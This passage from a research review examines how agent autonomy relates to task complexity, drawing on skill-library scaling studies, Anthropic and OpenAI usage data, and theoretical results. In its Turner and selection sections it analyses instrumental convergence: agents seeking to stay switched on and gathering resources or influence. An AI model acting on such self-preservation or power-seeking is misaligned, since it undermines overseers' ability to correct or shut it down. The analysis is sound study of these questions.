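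Li tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on artificial libraries of 5 to 200 skills. Accuracy stayed above 90% up to about 20 skills and fell to about 20% at 200. The fitted curve is

accuracy = α / (1 + (S/κ)^γ)

where S is the number of skills, α is the accuracy with very few skills (about 0.97), and κ is the library size at which accuracy halves. GPT-4o-mini had a κ of 91.8 and GPT-4o one of 83.5. The curve explained over 97% of the variation for both models.

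The decline is smooth, although Li compares it to a phase transition and to the limits of human working memory. The way Li built the libraries suggests a simpler explanation. The full set of 200 skills consists of 40 categories with five similar skills in each, so a model might always find the right category, however large the library, and then guess among the skills in it.

| Skills in library | Li's curve for GPT-4o-mini | Right category, then a guess |
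|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96% | 96% |
| 20 | 90% | 83% |
| 50 | 72% | 61% |
| 100 | 45% | 39% |
| 200 | 20% | 20% |

The guesser has no limit on the number of skills it can handle, yet its accuracy falls in much the same way, because larger libraries contain more skills from the same category. This would also explain why the stronger model did no better. κ may therefore reflect the test libraries more than the models.

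Li's other experiments also suggest that similarity between skills lowers accuracy. With 20 clearly different skills, both models chose correctly every time. When half of the 20 were near-copies of the other half, such as computing an average instead of a sum, accuracy fell by 18 to 30 points. With ten skills and two near-copies of each, GPT-4o-mini chose correctly only 37% of the time, whereas the fitted curve gives about 85% for an ordinary library of 30. Making the instructions ten times longer had no clear effect. Li did not test more than 20 clearly different skills, so the number of skills might still matter in much larger libraries.

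Grouping similar skills, so that the model first picked a group and then a skill within it, restored part of the lost accuracy. In libraries of 60 to 120 skills, grouping raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 45% to between 83% and 85%, but GPT-4o's only from about 63% to 72%. The skills within each group were near-synonyms, such as "Calculate Sum" and "Compute Total", so some of the remaining errors might have been harmless in practice.

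Grouping can also make search less accurate in larger libraries. In *SkillGATE* (2026), as the library grew from 1,000 to 26,262 skills, the share of searches that ranked the right skill first fell by 38 percentage points for a method that relied only on a tree of groups, compared with 10 points for plain ranking by similarity. Choosing the wrong group near the top of the tree rules out the right skill, and deeper trees create more chances for such mistakes. A method that could recover from them had the smallest drop.

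Li's curve does not extend to libraries of this size. It predicts practically zero accuracy at 100,000 skills, but one search method in *SkillZip* (2026) still found the right skill 41.8% of the time, down from 72.1% with 200. These systems search an index, whereas Li's models read the whole list, so the results differ in method as well as library size. The errors were of the same kind, though, as the method returned a similar but wrong skill 48.2% of the time, up from 8.5%. Adding links between related skills may not help much, because in *Comparative Approaches to Agent Retrieval over Large Skill Libraries* (2026), 98.6% of such links joined skills that the similarity search had already connected.

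## How much autonomy a task demands

The autonomy an agent needs is how far it must choose and carry out actions without human direction or approval. Unlike the number of tools or the dependence between steps, it depends on who supervises the agent and how, as well as on the task itself. Harder tasks may demand more autonomy, but most of the evidence measures something else, usually how much autonomy people choose to give.

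### Demanded, sustained and granted autonomy

The autonomy a task demands is the minimum independence an agent needs to complete it. Emergency braking in a car is a simple task, but it demands a lot of autonomy because no one could approve the decision in time. Drafting a law is far more complex, yet a person could approve every sentence. The autonomy a system can sustain is how far it gets on its own before its work goes wrong. The autonomy users grant is how far they let it go before they check its work, which may be more or less than the system can handle.

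*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. Developers can make an agent involve the user at every step or hardly at all without changing its abilities. The essay therefore defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role.

A time horizon measures none of the three directly. It is closest to sustained autonomy, since METR's agents work alone, but it is measured in human working time, not the agent's. It also doesn't show that a task needs an unsupervised agent, since a person could approve every command in a five-hour programming task.

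One reason to expect long tasks to demand more autonomy is that supervisors have limited patience. Suppose a supervisor takes ten seconds to check an action and has ten minutes available, enough for 60 checks. They can approve every action in a 60-action task, but the agent has to take ten actions per check in a 600-action task and a hundred in a 6,000-action task. If the supervisor's time is fixed, the number of actions per check grows in proportion to the number of actions in the task. This is only a calculation, and it fails when one check at the end is enough, but the predicted curve could be tested against usage data.

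### What Anthropic found in its usage data

The most detailed study of granted autonomy is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It draws on sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and on about a million tool calls through its public API, which other companies' software uses to run Claude. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message. The API data cover more kinds of work, but Anthropic could not link the calls into whole tasks.

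For each API call, Claude read the instructions and the conversation so far, then judged how complex the goal was and whether a person was involved. Editing a line of code counted as minimal complexity and writing a compiler as high.

| Measure | At the low end | At the high end |
|---|---|---|
| API calls with human involvement, by complexity of the goal | 87% (minimal) | 67% (high) |
| Claude Code sessions with full automatic approval, by user's experience | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (750 sessions) |
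| Claude Code turns that the user interrupted, by user's experience | 5% (about 10 sessions) | about 9% (experienced users) |

People were less involved in complex work. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, which fits the arithmetic above. It also suggests that complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users, who give agents more freedom anyway. If the second explanation is right, the fall in involvement from 87% to 67% is weak evidence of how much autonomy the tasks require.

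The complexity rating may also partly measure human involvement, which it is supposed to predict. Another of Anthropic's examples of a high-complexity goal is autonomously finding unknown security flaws. If Claude counted independence as part of complexity, complex goals would show less human involvement almost by definition. Both percentages are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

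The rise in automatic approvals is consistent with the rise in interruptions, because new users who approve every action have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Part of the rise in automatic approvals may just reflect users changing a setting, since Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check replaced manual approval as the default on most plans in August, after users had been approving 97% of requests.

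The agent also limited its own autonomy. On the most complex goals, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest goals. In 35% of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches. In 13%, it asked about a vague or incomplete request, and in 12% it needed a password or other access. Complex work thus involved less approval of individual actions but more consultation about what to do, a difference that a single scale of autonomy would hide.

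Half of all Claude Code turns, measured from when it starts working to when it stops, lasted less than about 45 seconds, and this barely changed over several months. The longest turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The growth was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that models can handle more autonomy than users give them, a gap it calls a deployment overhang.

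As further support, Anthropic compares the longest turns, at about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. This warning matters more than the comparison, because an agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in 43 minutes, and the gap would disappear. The smooth growth is better evidence, though a changing mix of users could have produced some of it, since the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. The published curve also pools tasks of every complexity, so it can't show whether harder tasks led to longer turns.

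Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest category of tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This suggests that Claude Code was becoming able to work more autonomously. But Claude rated both the difficulty of the tasks and whether they succeeded, and the staff may have become better at giving instructions.

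Another part of the study provides some of the best evidence that autonomy is not the same as complexity. Claude scored the autonomy of API calls from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Routine health checks on computer systems scored 8.0, automatic meeting reminders 7.6, and bug fixes in live web applications 4.8. The checks and reminders are simple, but they repeat at all hours and no one wants to approve each one. Anthropic picked these groups as extreme examples, so they don't rule out an overall correlation, but they do show that a task can run with a lot of autonomy and hardly any complexity.

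### Who decides, and how much work one instruction starts

Anthropic's follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), measured autonomy by who makes the decisions. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. An instruction led to about 10 actions on average, with about 8 when the user kept control of execution and about 16 when Claude took control of planning.

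The agent also did more per instruction for people who knew their subject. Sessions that Claude rated as novice averaged about five actions per instruction, and expert sessions averaged 12. Most of this difference seems to come from the work experts do and the models they use. With controls for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each of the four steps from novice to expert added 9% to the number of actions, or about 41% in total, compared with a raw difference of 140%.

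OpenAI's data show that people are asking Codex, its counterpart to Claude Code, for larger pieces of work. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that by May 2026, 25.6% of individual users made at least one request a month that would take an experienced person more than eight hours, up from 2.1%. A model estimated these times from the transcripts, and OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) calls them directional rather than exact. The figures describe what people requested, whether or not Codex completed it.

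Users tended to ask for the largest piece of work first. The opening request in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of human work. Users who follow a large opening request with small corrections may still be supervising closely, so request size is a poor measure of how much autonomy they grant.

Total running time can mislead in a similar way, because it adds up the hours of agents running at the same time. Three agents that each run for an hour total three hours, but this doesn't show that one of them could be left alone for that long. On an average day in June, OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile had about 71 hours of Codex turns, which is only possible with several agents at once. The median employee had 2.5 hours. Outside OpenAI, about two-thirds of users never ran two agents at the same time during the week Johnston and colleagues examined.

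Later figures suggest that people still supervise most business use of AI. Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, looked at when companies use AI. If agents worked around the clock, Sunday would account for about 14% of the week's tokens. Its share fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to Sunday's 6.5% share of ordinary company card transactions. Kharazian concludes that employees start and supervise most AI use during working hours. The weekly pattern is good evidence about when the work starts but weaker evidence about supervision, because an agent that answers customers without human help would also do less on Sundays if fewer customers contacted it then.

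More conversation may also help the work succeed. In June 2026 data from Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, about a third of single-turn conversations with its cloud agents produced a proposed code change, and developers accepted 67% of those changes. Over four-fifths of conversations with 12 or more turns produced one, and developers accepted 59%, so the chance of ending with an accepted change rose from about 22% to at least 47%. Part of that increase probably comes from people abandoning hopeless conversations early rather than from the extra turns.

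How much agents can do without help depends heavily on the type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete on their own 46% of research tasks that last two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference (running trained models). Agents are already fairly good at monitoring training runs even though it requires them to keep working unsupervised, which shows that the autonomy a task demands is separate from its difficulty.

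### Whether agents adjust to the task

If complex tasks demand a different way of working, a good agent should notice and adapt. Mehtiyev and Assunção, who showed how easily task difficulty can confound studies of run length, also tested whether agents adapt in this way. For six of their coding agents, they measured how long the agent explored before its first edit, how much of the early part of the run it spent editing, and how much of the whole run it spent testing. They compared these measures with the number of lines in the correct fix.

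The agents worked in much the same way whether the fix was small or large. An agent using Claude 3 Opus began editing at once, while one using Claude 4 Sonnet took nine to ten steps before its first edit. The stronger agents spent 35% to 37% of their steps on testing at every size of fix, and the weaker ones spent 12% to 19%. The researchers conclude that agents apply a fixed strategy and lack a way to assess a task's complexity.

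However, their own results show that the size of a fix is a poor measure of complexity. Twelve tasks that no agent solved needed changes to only one file, averaging 4.75 lines. Twenty-five similar tasks that every agent solved averaged 3.76 lines, a difference that could be due to chance. In ten of the 12 unsolved tasks, the best agents failed because they repaired the wrong part of the program's structure or misjudged how much to change. It may therefore not matter much if an agent ignores the number of lines.

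The agents ran longer on harder tasks, but they divided the work between reading, editing and testing in the same way. The models ranged from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, so newer agents may be more flexible. Claude Code adapts to complex goals by asking more questions, which this benchmark could not detect because its agents had no user to consult.

### Turner's law of open options

Usage data describe what people and agents do now, while a few theoretical results address what a complex environment would require or encourage. One of these results has the form of a scaling law and concerns instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on.

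In 2021, the alignment researcher Alex Turner proved that if one choice keeps n times as many options open as another, then for any goal, the first choice is optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of the goal's permuted versions. A goal here is a reward function, which assigns a number to each state of the world, and a permuted version shuffles those numbers among the states.

1. An agent can take some candy now, or wait and then choose one of three other outcomes.
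2. Give the four outcomes four different values. There are 24 ways to assign them.
3. The candy gets the highest value in six of these. Waiting is optimal in the other 18, which is three-quarters, or 3/(3 + 1).

The share is 90% when n is 9 and 99% when n is 99. The words "at least" allow for ties. If two of the four outcomes share the highest value, waiting always leads to at least one of them, so it is optimal in every version, but in half of the versions the candy is equally good. The theorem would therefore be false if "optimal" were replaced with "strictly better". Turner only conjectured a strict version, for almost all reward functions.

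"Options" also has a precise meaning here, since the outcomes available after one choice must contain n separate copies of those available after the other. The result also assumes that the agent acts optimally, or extremely close to it, in a finite world that it can fully observe, and that it cares about its long-run average reward. An impatient agent can behave differently. If each step of delay halves a reward, waiting earns nothing, and the four outcomes are worth between 0.7 and 1, the agent should always take the candy, because even the best later outcome is worth at most 0.5 to it.

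Because n measures a ratio, a more complex world does not necessarily strengthen the effect. If every choice leads to twice as many outcomes as before, n stays the same. Turner argues that the ratio is enormous for survival, because an agent that keeps running can do far more than one that has stopped. On that view, complexity matters because it mostly adds options for agents that are still running.

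A more serious objection is that developers do not pick goals at random from a set of shuffled versions. Most ways of shuffling the rewards for tidying a room would reward some arbitrary arrangement of socks, which no developer would train for. The share of shuffled goals of a given kind is therefore not the probability that a real system has a goal of that kind. Turner later also rejected the assumption that a reward function specifies a trained system's goal. Rewards change a network's behaviour during training, but the network need not end up pursuing reward.

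The theorem is a mathematical result about optimal behaviour, not a curve fitted to measurements. It also does not establish whether a task demands autonomy, because an optimal agent might keep its options open by asking a person before doing anything irreversible.

### Deeper goals and better world models

Jonathan Richens and colleagues came closer to establishing what complexity requires in a 2025 theorem, although it concerns knowledge rather than autonomy. They proved that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must contain a world model, which here means predictions of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. Deeper goals require a more accurate model.

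The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals the agent may have to achieve in sequence. Suppose that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that an action leads to a particular next state. Anyone who can observe the agent's choices can then calculate an estimate whose error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

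The calculation gives the agent a choice between two goals. Both involve trying the action many times, but one is to end up in the chosen state at most k times and the other is to end up there more than k times. A competent agent pursues whichever is more likely, so the value of k at which it switches goals shows roughly how often it expects the action to lead to that state. Deeper goals allow more trials and a more precise estimate.

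For an even chance (P = 0.5) and an agent that always achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate, the bound gives these values:

| Depth of goals | Largest possible error in the estimate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.075 |
| 1,000 | 0.024 |

The maximum error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the depth, so halving the error takes about four times the depth. The agent's competence matters less. At depth 100, an agent that achieves only half the best possible success rate still has an error of at most 0.10. At depth 1, where every goal is immediate, there is no bound, and an agent can succeed without any such model.

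The proof assumes that the world has a finite number of states, that its rules never change, that the agent can observe it fully and that every state is reachable from every other. It also requires competence at all goals up to the given depth, so a system that completes one very long task does not necessarily qualify. The program that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi made over a million moves, but it needed only a rule for choosing the next one.

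It also leaves open whether the agent uses its world model to plan. We can recover the model's predictions from the agent's choices, but they might be spread through many learned habits. An agent with an excellent world model can still ask for permission at every step.

### Whether complex environments select for agents

Some alignment researchers make the broader, informal claim that selecting systems for faster learning and higher scores in larger, more varied environments will eventually produce agents that pursue goals, even if developers did not set out to build any.

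One argument for this starts with a system that has memorised a good response to each of a limited number of situations. It handles a new situation by adapting its response to the most similar one it knows, which works as long as the two are close. If situations differ in 20 yes-or-no features, there are about a million possible situations, and a memory with about a million entries can cover them all. With 40 features, the same memory covers about one in a million. If the right response also changes quickly from one situation to the next, similarity is no longer a reliable guide, and the system has to work out what is going on and compute a response.

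This account of why complexity would favour world models is plausible, and it agrees with the theorem by Richens and colleagues. The argument that systems with world models would also pursue goals is weaker, because a system might calculate a good action from its model of the situation without searching for ways to achieve anything in the long run.

The other argument is that a good strategy for many difficult goals is to gather resources such as knowledge, money or influence first, use them to gather more, and pursue the goal itself later. Systems that plan this way would therefore outcompete those that do not. Supporters of this argument compare agents to cars, which carry their own engines and can serve almost any journey, whereas a conveyor belt serves only one. They accept that the claim is empirical, and so far it rests mostly on analogies.

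Eric Drexler set out the opposing view in 2019, which he called "comprehensive AI services". Many narrow systems could share complex work, each with a limited task and limited time, while people decide how to combine them. Companies already divide work this way, and no single employee has to understand or control all of it. The million-move Tower of Hanoi, with a separate call for each move, is a small example.

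Supporters of agents reply that an agent can use the same services and will coordinate them faster than a person would. Some tasks also divide better than others. Separate calls were enough for the Tower of Hanoi, but in Kim and colleagues' Minecraft tasks, dividing the work among agents made the results much worse. Drexler's proposal seems strongest where people can specify in advance what each service should receive and return, and weakest where nobody knows the next step until the previous one is finished.

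Dividing the work also may not reduce the autonomy of the whole system. Each call in the Tower of Hanoi task had almost no autonomy, but the program that made the calls carried out a million moves without human approval. Narrow services keep people in control only if people make the decisions between one service and the next.

### The missing measurement

Nobody appears to have measured how the autonomy a task requires changes with its complexity. Anthropic's comparison of API calls comes closest, but it measures how involved people were, not how involved they needed to be. Its complexity scale also depends on a model's judgement, and the published result compares only the two ends of that scale.

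An experiment could vary task length and autonomy separately. Researchers would take one family of tasks with a measurable length and give the same agent different limits on how many actions it may take before a person checks its work. At each length, the autonomy the task demands would be the lowest limit at which the agent still finishes to a fixed standard and within a fixed amount of the supervisor's time. The autonomy the agent can sustain would be the highest limit at which its work still meets the standard. If the demanded autonomy grew faster with task length than the sustained autonomy, the two would cross at some length, beyond which the agent could not do the work with the supervision available.
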